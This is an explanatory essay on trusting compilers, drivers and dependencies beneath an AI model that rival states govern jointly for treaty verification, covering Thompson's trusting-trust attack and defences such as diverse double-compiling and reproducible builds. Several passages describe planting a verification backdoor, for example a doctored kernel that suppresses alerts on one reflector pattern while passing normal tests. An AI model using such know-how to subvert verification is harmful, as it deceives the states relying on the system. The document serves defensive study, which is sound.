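# Trust in compilers, frameworks and software dependencies between rival states

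## The software beneath a jointly governed model

A jointly governed model is an AI model whose weights, software and updates two or more states must agree on. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Software here means everything between the weights and the chip that does the arithmetic. Rival states might want such a model to check compliance with a treaty, since neither would readily accept results from a model the other ran alone. No such model exists, so claims about how someone might attack one are inferences from ordinary software and earlier arms control.

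Several proposals would need a jointly governed model, or something close to it. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel's *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025) reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant" and that no further action had followed by December. In August 2026 the convention still lacked formal verification arrangements, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

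The obvious difficulty is deciding who would run the system. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* predicts that some governments will resist control by one country or a single company. The article suggests a one-year voluntary pilot that would publish policy-level summaries but no code or models. That might be enough for a pilot, but if a permanent system also withheld its code and models, an accused state would have no way to check the software behind the accusation.

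Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want a shared laboratory for a different purpose, to end the race between the two countries. Their laboratory would train one base model, tune it into an American and a Chinese version, and give each country roughly half the computing power for running them. They worry that a state that only promised to share its best model would hand over an inferior one. The same worry applies to the software beneath the model, though Goldstein and Salib do not discuss it. Two states with identical weights can still get different answers if one of them controls that software.

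Other proposals draw on arms control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections without Inspectors* (2025) sketches a successor to New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty whose term ran to February 2026, in which satellites would replace on-site visits and algorithms would alert remote inspectors to unusual activity. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that carry out a state's instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified, where each could run checks on the other's secret data without seeing it. They think states could verify a pooled project today, but would need about five years of serious effort before they could verify compliance with rules about what happens inside data centres.

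### Source code, executables and fingerprints

Programmers write source code, which is text that other people can read and review. New START allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, so a treaty program might contain the line "if deployed > 700, report a violation". A processor cannot run that line. A compiler, which is itself a program, translates it into an executable: the machine instructions that do run. On an Intel-type processor the comparison with 700 can become the five bytes 3D BC 02 00 00, and the jump to the reporting routine can begin with the byte 7F. Change 7F to 7E and the program reports every state that keeps the limit and clears every state that breaks it. The source still reads exactly as before. (A compiler can make such a change itself, and Ken Thompson showed in 1984 how to hide the trick from anyone who reads the compiler's own source.)

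Most programs rely on other software. A treaty program that reads satellite pictures will probably use an existing library to open TIFF files, and that library may use another, zlib, to decompress them. Both are dependencies, outside software that the program needs in order to be built or to run. The people who maintain them are upstream of the treaty program, and their updates can become part of it even if the official who approved it has never heard of zlib.

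Engineers check that a file has not changed by computing its hash, a short fingerprint. Under the common SHA-256 method, the hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Two states that each hold a copy of a 500-gigabyte file can compare their 64-character hashes to know whether the copies match in every bit.

A digital signature also shows who issued a file. The publisher combines the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. If a chip maker signs a driver update, a technician in Beijing or Geneva can confirm that nobody altered it on the way. The signature would still be valid if the maker's own government had ordered a back door into the update, because hashes and signatures identify a file and its issuer but don't show what the file does.

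### From a question to an answer

One idea in the Federation of American Scientists' report is to lay metal chains across the roads to a warhead store. Passing trucks would move the chains but wind would not, and a radar satellite can detect whether they have moved between passes. Suppose two states ask a jointly governed model whether anything has crossed the chains since Tuesday.

An ordinary program first turns the question and the two radar images into lists of numbers. The framework, a large library for writing, training and running models, loads the weights into memory and lays out the model's operations, most of which multiply large tables of numbers. A machine-learning compiler then merges steps and rearranges data to make that plan run faster, and produces GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics chip. For the most common operations, the framework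 usually skips the compiler and calls kernels from a library that the chip maker has already tuned.

The driver is the software through which the operating system controls the chip. It reserves memory on the chip, copies in the weights and kernels, and queues the work. On Nvidia's chips, it can also do the final translation into instructions for the particular chip model. Firmware, the small programs that run on the chip's own controllers, starts the chip, manages its power and checks signatures on some of the code it loads. The chip multiplies and adds to produce a score for every word or part of a word that could come next in the answer. Software picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

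| Layer | Typical supplier | Is the source public? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's developer | Weights have no source code in the usual sense; some developers publish the file, others keep it secret |
| Framework | PyTorch (begun at Meta, now under the Linux Foundation), JAX (Google), MindSpore (Huawei) | Yes |
| Machine-learning compiler | PyTorch's own, XLA (Google), Triton (begun at OpenAI), TensorRT (Nvidia) | Mostly; the core of TensorRT is closed |
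| Libraries of GPU kernels | The chip maker, such as Nvidia with cuBLAS and cuDNN | Nvidia's main libraries are closed; AMD publishes much of its equivalent |
| Driver | The chip maker | In part: Nvidia publishes the portion that runs inside the Linux kernel and withholds much of the rest |
| Firmware | The chip maker | Rarely |
| Chip | Nvidia, AMD, Google or Huawei as designer, with a foundry such as TSMC | No |

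The software layers that any competent state can read are near the top of the stack, while those nearest the arithmetic come from a handful of companies that treat them as trade secrets. These closed layers matter because, as Harack and colleagues argue, a person who believes what a digital system reports must typically trust the whole stack, including the processors, the memory, the operating system and the supply chain that delivered them. They allow some exceptions, since encryption lets two secure machines largely ignore the network between them, and a person can check certain cryptographic proofs while trusting only the computer that does the checking.

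### Why freezing the weights is not enough

A natural first clause in any agreement would fix the model's weights. Each state would hash the weights file and keep the hash, and neither could alter the file without the other's consent. The clause is worth having, but the weights are only one of the things that determine the model's answers.

A toy model with two weights makes this easy to see. Let *a* measure how far the radar echo near the chain has changed, and *b* how far the ground around it has changed, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The model raises an alert when

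0.6*a* + 0.5*b* > 1.

On Tuesday's images *a* is 0.90 and *b* is 0.94, so the score is 0.54 + 0.47 = 1.01, and the inspectors get their alert. Then the library that shrinks the images is updated, and the new version averages neighbouring pixels a little differently. Now *b* comes out as 0.90, the score is 0.99, and the inspectors get no alert. The weights are still 0.6 and 0.5, and their hash is the same.

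A real model has billions of weights and many more places where this can happen. Operators can put standing instructions before every question, change the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words, or add a filter that blocks some answers. Even the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the last digits of a score.

The two states could freeze all of that as well. CSET's *AI Verification* suggests hashing a system's software, so that inspectors have a record of the expected design and can monitor it over the long term. A full set of hashes would have revealed the change in the image library. But a complete freeze leaves any security hole later found in the frozen versions unpatched, and replacement chips may not work with the old driver, so one side will eventually ask for an update. A freeze would also preserve any back door that was already there when the two sides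 took their hashes.

### What each state has to fear

Each state is both a possible attacker and a possible victim, and each is likely to control part of the system. Suppose the model runs on American chips in a data centre in China. Washington has leverage over the companies that write the driver and firmware, while Beijing has physical control of the machines. Harack and colleagues warn that, against a great power, "unrestricted physical access to hardware undermines all potential hardware governance". Moving the machines to a neutral country would weaken Beijing's position but barely change Washington's. Open-source layers belong to neither government, but people in both countries can propose changes to them.

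*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states may spend billions of dollars on subverting verification. Nobody has observed such spending, but it seems the right assumption for planning when subversion could let a state hide an arsenal.

The most direct fear is that a rival will alter the software to hide its own violations. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) calls this a "verification backdoor", which a state plants while helping to build the checking system so that it can feign compliance later. In the chain example, a doctored kernel could subtract 0.02 from the score whenever a certain pattern appeared in the image. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the inspected state place radar reflectors beside its roads to make movement easier to measure.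 A state that had planted the kernel could arrange its reflectors in that pattern and drive its trucks out. The model would behave normally on every other image, so it would pass tests on ordinary images.

Reversing the sign makes the same kernel produce false accusations. A state might want these as a pretext for leaving a treaty, or to force inspections on its rival. Much of the same effect can arise by accident. The Georgetown article notes that 113 states submitted reports under the Biological Weapons Convention and that 74 of them kept their reports restricted. A system trained only on the public reports would mostly flag the states that had been open. The article recommends that any flag come with reasons and a period for written reply. That is sensible, but a written reply settles little if the accused state says the software is wrong and neither side can inspect it.

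A model that checks missile bases or laboratories handles material that the inspected state would never hand over, and altered software could leak it through the timing of replies or the choice between two equally good words. Data can also leak without using the network. Harack and colleagues point out that someone who samples a graphics chip's power draw a thousand times a second can extract data from it, even where the chip keeps the data encrypted from its operator. Unaltered software can leak too, if the side asking the questions designs them so that the answers reveal more than whether the inspected state is complying.

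Guarding against one of these dangers can make another worse. To rule out a hidden back door, a state needs deep access to the machines, which is also what a spy would want. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of inspectors who learn what security systems protect a data centre while certifying how much computing power it holds. An essay in War on the Rocks treats this kind of trade-off as the central difficulty of AI verification. Bucknall and colleagues would reduce the conflict by developing the verification software in the open and offering large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. This could work well for new code, but it would help less with firmware that a company already sells and will not publish.

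### Malice and accident

The toy model twice failed to raise an alert, once because a library changed how it shrinks pictures and once because of a planted kernel. In both cases, the inspectors see only that trucks left and no alert came. A capable attacker will try to keep sabotage indistinguishable from an accident by choosing a flaw that resembles a common programming mistake.

Finding the flaw may not settle whether someone planted it, either. Harack and colleagues observe that researchers have repeatedly found major security holes in most hardware and software, so a hole in a treaty system is weak evidence of sabotage. The odds of sabotage after a discovery equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much more likely such a flaw is under sabotage than by accident. If the attacker has imitated an ordinary bug well, that multiplier is close to 1 and the odds barely change. Two rival states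 that began by putting the chance of sabotage at one in two and one in a hundred can therefore examine the same bug and each stay close to its original estimate.

Some flaws are easier to recognize as deliberate. For example, it is hard to imagine an innocent use for code that searches an image for one particular arrangement of reflectors. But recognizing such a flaw requires reading the code, and only the supplier can read the code in the closed layers.

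According to the Federation of American Scientists, nuclear arms control inspections rarely uncover outright violations, and a party's refusal to cooperate or to clarify when asked is a better sign of cheating. The software equivalent would be to watch how a supplier responds when the other state asks for the source code, the build records or an explanation. A refusal is a weaker signal here than it was with missiles, because a chip company has commercial reasons to refuse such a request from anyone, and an honest supplier may well give the same reply as a dishonest one.

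## How a compiler can hide a back door that its source does not show

Suppose the supplier hands over its source code, and both states read it and find nothing wrong. The data centre still runs an executable that a compiler made, not the source code they read. The US Air Force faced this problem in the early 1970s, when it wanted to run Multics, an operating system sold by Honeywell, in the Pentagon. Paul Karger and Roger Schell reviewed the system's security and, to show what an enemy could do, planted a harmless back door in the development copy at MIT. Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon without noticing, and nobody found it until about a year after the review came out, according to their paper *Thirty Years Later* (2002).

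A buyer can guard against back doors by compiling the source itself, and the Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to deliver the Multics source for that purpose. The 1974 review described how a back door could still get in. Someone could alter the compiler so that it added one whenever it compiled the operating system. Because the Multics compiler was written in the language it compiled, the altered version could also recognize its own source and put the alteration back whenever somebody rebuilt the compiler.

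Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, read about the idea and built it. He explained how in his Turing Award lecture of October 1983, published the following August. He could no longer find the review, so he credited an "unknown Air Force document". Karger and Schell later gave him a copy.

### Thompson's three steps

The lecture, Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), begins with a student puzzle: write a program that prints its own source. Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, gives an example in the language Python:

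`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

The first half stores some text under the name *s*. The second half prints that text, with a quoted copy of it in place of the `%r`. The doubled percent sign prints as a single one, so the output matches the line above exactly. Such a program can also include any amount of extra code and will reproduce that too.

The second step shows how a compiler can keep a fact that no longer appears in its source. The Unix C compiler was itself written in C. Thompson imagines adding support for `\v`, which stands for a vertical tab, character number 11. At first a programmer can't use `\v` in the compiler's source, because the existing compiler would reject it. So the programmer writes 11, compiles, and installs the result as the official compiler. That compiler accepts `\v`, so the programmer can replace the 11 with `\v` and compile again. The number is no longer in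 the source, but each new compiler gets it from the one that compiled it.

In the third step, Thompson adds two pieces of code to the compiler. One detects the source of the Unix login program and makes the compiled program also accept a password Thompson knows. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this code, so the other piece detects the source of the compiler itself and inserts both pieces into the compiled result, using the self-printing trick from the first step. Thompson compiles this version once, installs it, and deletes both pieces from the source.

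Cox asked Thompson for the original code in 2023 and ran it on a simulated 1970s Unix system. The table is based on that run.

| Build | Source | Compiler used | Resulting executable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compiler, clean | Original, clean | Clean compiler, 10,724 bytes |
| 2 | Compiler, with both back doors added | Original, clean | Infected compiler, 12,918 bytes |
| 3 | Compiler, clean | From build 2 | Infected compiler, 12,918 bytes |
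| 4 | Compiler, clean | From build 3 | Infected compiler, identical to build 3 |
| 5 | Login program, clean | From build 4 | Login program that accepts "codenih" as the password for any account |

Builds 1 and 3 start from the same clean source file, so even a careful reviewer who read it before build 3 would find no back door in it. Only build 2 used the malicious source, and Thompson could delete it straight afterwards.

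The attack takes 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. It edits the source text as the compiler reads it in, which surprised Cox, who had expected it to work deep inside the compiler. When it reaches the line of the login program that encrypts the typed password, it adds a few instructions to the end of that line. It recognizes the compiler's own source by three lines in a fixed order. It switches itself off when a programmer asks to see the text at this intermediate stage, where the additions would be visible. Cox also wrote a version for the modern Go compiler, and it survived a rebuild from clean source in the same way.

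### How the Bell Labs compiler gave itself away

Thompson's infected compiler spread to another group at Bell Labs, known as PWB, but apparently no further. Cox dates the code to between June 1974 and June 1975. According to McIlroy (2021), in the Unix history mailing list thread *Thompson trojan put into practice*, someone at PWB noticed an experimental compiler on the research machine and copied it. Thompson has said he arranged this. PWB's login program eventually had the back door too.

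In the same thread, Thompson (2021) wrote that when PWB recompiled the compiler, it came out one byte larger, and then another byte larger the next time. "The extra byte was my bug," he wrote. (Cox points out that Unix then rounded executables up to an even number of bytes, so the file must have grown by two bytes every second time.) PWB's programmers played with the compiler until they broke the part that copied itself, and Thompson is not sure they ever understood what they had. Linderman (2021) remembers instead that a colleague listed the names inside the executable and found a subroutine that appeared nowhere in the source. Both accounts describe events from more than four decades earlier and may not be reconcilable, but they agree that the clue came from the executable.

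Wheeler (2009) wrote in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that nobody ever detected the attack. He now corrects this on the dissertation's web page, and warns against expecting future attackers to make the mistake that led to its detection. An attacker can catch this mistake by compiling the compiler twice and comparing the results. The code that Thompson sent to Cox doesn't contain it.

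Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code will protect people who use untrusted code. Build 3 proves this if it means that clean source does not guarantee a clean executable, but it doesn't prove that the back door is impossible to find. Anyone who has a clean compiler for comparison can easily spot an infected one that is 2,194 bytes larger. Inspecting the executable is difficult because the inspection tools were also compiled and could also be compromised. According to Wheeler's dissertation, Thompson also tampered with the disassembler, which translates machine instructions into a form people can read, in his demonstration.

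Thompson also said that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself, a claim that goes well beyond his experiment. People can check things they did not make. For compilers, Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling, which uses a second, independent compiler to test whether an executable matches its source.

### Would the back door survive years of updates?

PWB had the infected compiler for a short time and hardly changed it. A compiler in use today changes constantly, and the back door works only while it still matches its targets' source code. Thompson's code looks for exact strings of between 13 and 21 characters. If a programmer renamed one variable in the login program or added a space, the next login program would be clean. If either of the first two lines that identify the compiler changed, the next compiler would also be clean, and nobody would know that it had been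 infected. A change to the third line would be worse for the attacker, because the new compiler would contain a call to a missing routine and fail to build, and the error message would name the routine.

The attack was already this fragile when Thompson wrote it. Cox found that it does not work on the version of Unix released in June 1974, because the compiler processed a slightly different set of files.

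Wheeler's dissertation points out that an attacker can compensate by adding more triggers. Suppose, for illustration, that a trigger has a 90% chance of surviving each year of changes. Its chance of surviving ten years is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With five independent triggers, each able to copy the whole back door, the chance that at least one still works after ten years is 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88%. Real triggers would not be independent, since a rewrite of the compiler could break all five at once. But an attacker who still had access to the developers' machines could update the triggers. And if a trigger misfired, programmers might mistake the failure for an ordinary compiler bug and work around it.

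An attacker can also broaden the triggers, but Wheeler argued in a comment on LWN, a Linux news site, that this corrupts more programs and that each corrupted program is another chance for someone to notice.

*Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a back door placed in strip, a small utility that removes unneeded information from finished executables. Strip doesn't read source code, so changes to the source can't disrupt the attack. When the Linux distribution NixOS builds itself, an older copy of strip processes each new copy, which is enough to pass on the infection. The researchers tampered with one copy at the start and built a complete graphical installer. Of the 3,791 programs they could start from the command line, 3,790 carried the back door, and the system still passed its functional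 tests. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions skip strip.

This was a single round of building on one distribution, so it doesn't show that the infection would last for years, but it removes the main reason for thinking it wouldn't. It also means two states worried about Thompson's attack can't look only at compilers. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) extends the concern to AI coding agents that write their own next versions.

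### Infections of real development tools

Attackers have infected programmers' tools in real attacks, though the best-known cases are cruder than Thompson's. In 2009 a virus called Win32.Induc turned up in copies of Delphi, a tool for writing Windows programs. Every program that an infected copy compiled carried the virus. Thompson's code changed only the login program and the compiler, so investigators would have far less to find.

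In 2015 attackers persuaded app developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's software for building iPhone apps. The security company FireEye estimated that the counterfeit, known as XcodeGhost, had added malicious code to more than 4,000 apps, and WeChat was among those affected. Because Apple's own Xcode was clean, a developer could have caught the fake by checking Apple's signature, and could stop further infections by installing the real one. Neither step helps if the publisher's official compiler is infected, because the publisher will sign it in good faith.

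On Wheeler's page, the programmer Mike Stute also describes an attack closer to Thompson's. He says that a former graduate student left behind a compiler that reinfected itself whenever anyone rebuilt it and put a back door in the login program. If the story is true, someone has used the full attack maliciously, but it rests on one person's account.

### When both states have approved the same source

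Washington and Beijing could read the source of a treaty program and of the compiler that will build it, approve both, and record the hashes. An infected compiler binary could still find the line that checks the limit of 700 and make the one-byte change that reverses its result, even though the reviewers on both sides had judged the source correctly.

The approval would even help the attacker. Thompson's triggers break easily because programmers keep changing the source, but here the two states have promised not to change it. A state that supplies the compiler after the review knows the exact text its triggers have to match. If the states freeze the compiler's executable as well, the back door no longer needs to copy itself, since nobody will rebuild the compiler.

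Cox says hardly anyone needs Thompson's method, because there are much easier ways to attack a supply chain. That is true of ordinary software, where few people check anything. Wheeler's dissertation points out that the easier attacks have known remedies. Reading the source can reveal a back door written there, and recompiling can expose a swapped executable. Two suspicious states would presumably do both. A determined rival would then have more reason to attack the compiler, and Wheeler thinks a government could put hundreds of experts on such a project for decades. An attacker could also target software that wasn't written for a treaty. Engineers build PyTorch and the Linux kernel with general-purpose compilers such as GCC and Clang, so an infected copy of one of these could affect a jointly governed model through the software it runs on. Machine-learning compilers offer another way in.

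If each state compiles the approved source on its own machines, comparing hashes of the executables will not show whether a compiler is infected. If both states use the same infected compiler, they will get the same infected executable, and the hashes will match. If they use different compilers, the hashes will almost certainly differ even when both compilers are uninfected, because two compilers rarely translate a program into the same instructions.

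## Checking a compiler with a second, independent compiler

Getting two different compilers to produce the same file takes two rounds of compiling. The programmer Henry Spencer suggested the method in a few sentences in 1998. David Wheeler named it diverse double-compiling and worked it out in a 2005 paper and then in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*.

Call the suspect compiler executable *A*, and the source its supplier says it came from *sA*. Some earlier compiler must have built *A*. That is the parent, and its source is *sP*. (The parent is often just an earlier build of the same compiler, in which case *sP* and *sA* are the same.) The tester also needs *T*, a second compiler from somewhere else. If c(*s*, *X*) stands for the executable that compiler *X* makes from source *s*, the tester computes

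stage 1 = c(*sP*, *T*)

stage 2 = c(*sA*, stage 1)

and checks whether stage 2 and *A* are identical in every bit.

The two files should be identical, even though *T* and the supplier's tools have nothing in common. Two C compilers will turn a program that prints the result of 2 + 2 into different executables, but both executables print 4. A compiler is also a program, and its output is another executable. Stage 1 and the supplier's parent compiler will differ internally, but both carry out the instructions in *sP*, so they should turn *sA* into the same file.

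Thompson's infected compiler would have failed this test. An unrelated C compiler would have made a clean stage 1 from his clean source, so stage 2 would also have been clean, and therefore smaller than the infected compiler.

Wheeler recommends first repeating the supplier's own build to see whether it gives *A* again. An infected compiler passes this check, but it is useful as a control. If the rebuild does not give *A*, the tester is missing some detail of how the supplier built the file, and the full test would fail for the same reason.

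### What the proof assumes

An automated theorem prover found the dissertation's three proofs, and a separate program checked them. The main proof shows that if stage 2 equals *A*, then *A* does what *sA* specifies and nothing else. It assumes that *T* compiles *sP* accurately and that the resulting compiler translates *sA* accurately. It also assumes that the tester carried out both stages and compared genuine copies with trustworthy tools.

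That would be of little use if honest compilers usually failed, so the second proof shows that they pass under certain conditions. The supplier's account of how it built *A* must be true. The parent must also be deterministic when it compiles *sA*, which means that the same input always gives the same output, whatever machine it runs on. (The third proof derives part of the supplier's account from the accuracy of the compiler that built the parent.)

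A mismatch means that at least one assumption is false, but it doesn't show which one. The cause could be a back door or a missing build setting. An executable with a few unused bytes added to the end would also fail, although it behaves exactly as its source specifies.

### What went wrong in the trials

Wheeler first tried the method on the Tiny C Compiler, or tcc, with GCC as the second compiler. The files did not match, and he traced the difference to two bugs in tcc. One made tcc use a six-byte form of some instructions where three bytes would do, but only when tcc had compiled itself. The other occurred when tcc stored the number 0.0 in twelve bytes but set only ten, leaving the last two with whatever was already in memory. Neither bug affected what the finished programs did. Once Wheeler had worked around both, the files matched.

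To test the method on a real back door, Wheeler used two small Lisp compilers that Wolfgang Goerigk had written, one correct and one corrupted. The corrupted one compiled an ordinary program properly and could reproduce itself from clean source, so it would have passed the usual checks. The output of double-compiling matched the correct compiler but not the corrupted one. Among the differences, Wheeler found instructions that looked for a login program.

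GCC was much harder to check. Wheeler's colleague Aaron Hatcher tried to check the copy shipped with Fedora Linux but could not rebuild it, because Fedora had not kept enough information about how it was made. Wheeler then built his own copy of GCC 3.0.4 to serve as the suspect compiler, and used Intel's compiler as the second one. GCC had stored the name of the build folder in the executable, so he had to use the same folder name. A harder problem was that GCC's build instructions skipped one library in the second round, so the finished compiler contained code produced by two different compilers, contrary to its documentation. After he corrected the instructions, the results were identical.

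None of the mismatches with tcc and GCC came from tampering, but Wheeler needed a lot of time to explain them, even with full access to the source and nobody trying to mislead him. Two rival states would have to investigate mismatches the same way while suspecting each other.

Others have since used the method. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes how developers rebuilt GNU Mes, a small C compiler, on three Linux distributions with three versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and got the same file every time. Wheeler cautions that versions of GCC are closely related, so their agreement adds only limited confidence. In a 2018 thesis, Skrimstad put a self-copying back door into the compiler for the Go language and showed how double-compiling with three starting compilers could detect it.

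### Why the second compiler can be untrustworthy

The method does more than replace one untrusted compiler with another, because *T* only has to translate one program, *sP*, accurately. That is much easier than what a compiler in daily use must do. *T* can be slow, full of bugs or even malicious, as long as none of that affects the result.

An infected *A* will pass only if *T* recognizes the same source and makes changes that lead to the same bytes. If *T* carries some other back door that affects the result, the files will differ and the tester will have reason to investigate. An attacker must therefore corrupt both compilers in matching ways before knowing which second compiler the tester will pick.

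The tester can make that very difficult. An old compiler is a good choice for *T* if it predates the suspect and comes from a copy that nobody could have altered since. So is one that the tester wrote and never published, or one with a mathematical proof of correctness. Running *T* on a different kind of processor guards against tampering in the original machine's software. Renaming the variables in *sP* before stage 1 would disable a trigger like Thompson's. The tester can also repeat the test with five different compilers.

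Two independently written compilers could share an innocent bug. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programmers who worked separately on the same specification often wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. But two teams would not both write, by coincidence, a back door that recognizes a login program and copies itself.

If a state dropped *A* and used *T* for everything because *T* is good enough to check *A*, it would depend completely on *T* and have nothing to check it against.

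### Two rivals run the test

Suppose the United States and China have agreed on a compiler executable, *A*, to build a treaty program. Both hold identical copies of *A*, the source and the build instructions. Each runs the test in its own laboratory with a second compiler that it keeps secret, and announces the result. If neither lies, there are four cases.

| Washington | Beijing | Likely explanation | Sensible next step |
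|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | *A* corresponds to its source | Accept *A* |
| Match | No match (or the reverse) | A fault in one state's second compiler or set-up, or the same back door in *A* and the other state's second compiler | Exchange stage 2 files and look at the differences |
| No match | No match, but both have the same stage 2 file | *A* did not come from this source in the declared way | Reject *A* unless the supplier can explain the difference |
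| No match | No match, and the stage 2 files differ | The build is not deterministic, or a second compiler is faulty or corrupt | Fix the build and repeat the test |

The third case is the strongest evidence against the supplier, because builds with two unrelated compilers gave the same result and the supplier's file doesn't match it. Even then, the mismatch might come from a folder name that the supplier forgot to mention.

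Lies about the test's result matter less because each state has its own result. If Washington has planted a back door in *A* and announces a match, Beijing's test will still fail unless Beijing's second compiler has the same back door. The false announcement works only on a state that skipped the test. Beijing could also hide its discovery of the back door by announcing a match. Washington would then go on relying on a back door that Beijing understands and can use to feed it false information.

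A false report of a mismatch is more troublesome, since a state could use one to stall. The other state should ask for the stage 2 file and the compiler that produced it, then repeat the run. A match would expose the lie. A more careful liar would prepare a faulty compiler in advance, but investigators should be able to trace the differing bytes back to the fault. If the accuser withholds its compiler as secret, the other state has only the accuser's word for the mismatch. Before testing, the two states could agree that secrecy ends once either reports a mismatch, and exchange hashes of their second compilers so that neither can swap in another later.

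A match can be much stronger evidence than a mismatch, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an infected *A* has a 2% chance of passing, and a clean one has a 20% chance of failing because of an innocent build problem. A match then divides the odds of infection by 40 (0.02/0.80), while a mismatch multiplies them by only about 5 (0.98/0.20). If one state initially puts the chance of infection at 50% and another puts it at 1%, a match brings both estimates below 3%, but a mismatch raises them to 83% and 5%, so the states still disagree about whether anything is wrong.

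If innocent failures fell from 20% to 1%, a mismatch would multiply the odds of infection by 98. The suspicious state would then be almost certain of infection, and the trusting one would put the chance at about 50%. Ordinary build problems are therefore worth fixing before the test.

### Builds that anyone can repeat

A build is reproducible if anyone who runs it with the same source and tools gets the same executable, bit for bit. Double-compiling requires the suspect compiler's build to be reproducible, and the treaty program's build must be reproducible too. Once both states have accepted the compiler, each can build the program at home, and matching hashes will show that the executable corresponds to the source they approved.

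Most of the obstacles are mundane. Many build tools write the current date into the files they produce, and some write the name of the folder they ran in. Others process files in whatever order the disk returns them. The *July 2026 report* (2026) from Reproducible Builds, a volunteer project that works on these problems, lists a font tool whose output varies with the time zone. Programmers can fix most of this by giving every build the same declared date and sorting anything whose order might vary, but they have to do it package by package. British inspectors found that they could not repeat Huawei's builds at all.

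Debian, one of the largest Linux distributions, announced in May in *bits from the release team* (2026) that its next release will exclude new packages that are not reproducible and updates that make an existing package unreproducible. A follow-up message from Debian (2026) allows exceptions. Machine Herald's *Debian Starts Blocking Non-Reproducible Packages From Testing* (2026), an AI-written news report, puts the share of reproducible packages at 98.29%, but only among packages that are the same on every type of processor. Those are mostly scripts, fonts and documentation, so the figure is weak evidence about compiled programs. For Nix, another large collection, a study in Reproducible Builds' *June 2026 report* (2026) found that up to 93% of packages were reproducible in 2024.

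Python packages, on which most AI software depends, do far worse. The July report describes a study of 12,180 popular releases from PyPI, the main public collection. Two automated rebuilding tools produced files identical to the published ones in only 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds. The researchers then wrote a program that ignores differences it can show to be harmless, and it accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that had started from equivalent source. Ignoring such differences is a reasonable compromise for a company deciding whether to install a package, but rival states would first have to agree on which differences are harmless, and an attacker would try to hide malicious code among them.

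Builds also become harder to reproduce over time. Another study in the July report tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the F-Droid app store had already confirmed as reproducible. Only 83% still built, and 94% of those gave identical files, so about 78% passed overall. Missing dependencies caused three-quarters of the build failures. Two states that want to recheck a program in ten years should each store every tool and library used to build it.

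Building a package twice on one's own machines shows that the process is repeatable, but not that the published file came from it. Reproducible Builds' *February 2026 report* (2026) describes a server that tries to recreate Debian's official packages, which is closer to what a treaty would need. An experimental tool in the June report refuses to install a package until independent rebuilders have confirmed it. With one rebuilder in each country, neither government could substitute an altered executable unnoticed. The makers of DevGuard, a German security tool, already do a similar check by building their software both on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and on infrastructure for the German government, then comparing the hashes.

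None of this replaces double-compiling, because the rebuilders may all share one infected compiler.

### Starting from a few hundred bytes

Another approach is to avoid relying on anyone's finished compiler. Every compiler executable came from an earlier one, and a distribution normally starts with a large set of executables that its developers simply accept. In Guix, a Linux distribution, the compilers now descend from only one such executable, a program of 357 bytes.

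The program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the corresponding bytes. For example, it turns "3D BC 02 00 00" into the five-byte instruction that compares a number with 700. It ignores comments, so programmers can note in the text what each byte is for. A specialist could check all 357 bytes of hex0 by hand.

Guix uses hex0 to make a slightly better version of hex0, then a simple assembler, which lets programmers write instruction names instead of numbers. The assembler builds a very basic C compiler, which leads to GNU Mes, then tcc, then an old version of GCC and finally a modern one. Every step after the first starts from human-readable text. mjg59 (2022) outlines much the same route in *Compiling Rust with GCC*, a reader's comment on LWN, and points out that the resulting compiler can serve as the second one in Wheeler's test.

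This suits two rivals because each can type in the seed and build every later stage from it without accepting a compiler executable from the other. But they would have to review the source of every stage, and GCC alone has millions of lines. Guix also runs these steps on an existing Linux kernel and uses a prebuilt copy of another program, Guile, to direct them. Wheeler points to builder-hex0, a project that removes the need for an existing kernel by building a small one from the same kind of seed.

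### Compilers written by AI

Writing a second compiler used to be expensive. In early 2026, Carlini reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude had written a 100,000-line C compiler for about $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux 6.9 kernel for three types of processor.

No one appears to have published a report of using an AI-written compiler for diverse double-compiling, but the Claude C compiler has some of the right qualities. shbhmrzd (2026), in *evaluating claude c compiler*, compared it with GCC on small programs and found that the executables differed in size but gave the same output. Jones (2026), in *An LLM generated C compiler*, found that it handles correct C well but is poor at detecting errors, and that at least one of its optimizations does nothing. These faults would be serious in everyday use but hardly matter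 for diverse double-compiling, where the second compiler only has to translate one program that is already known to work.

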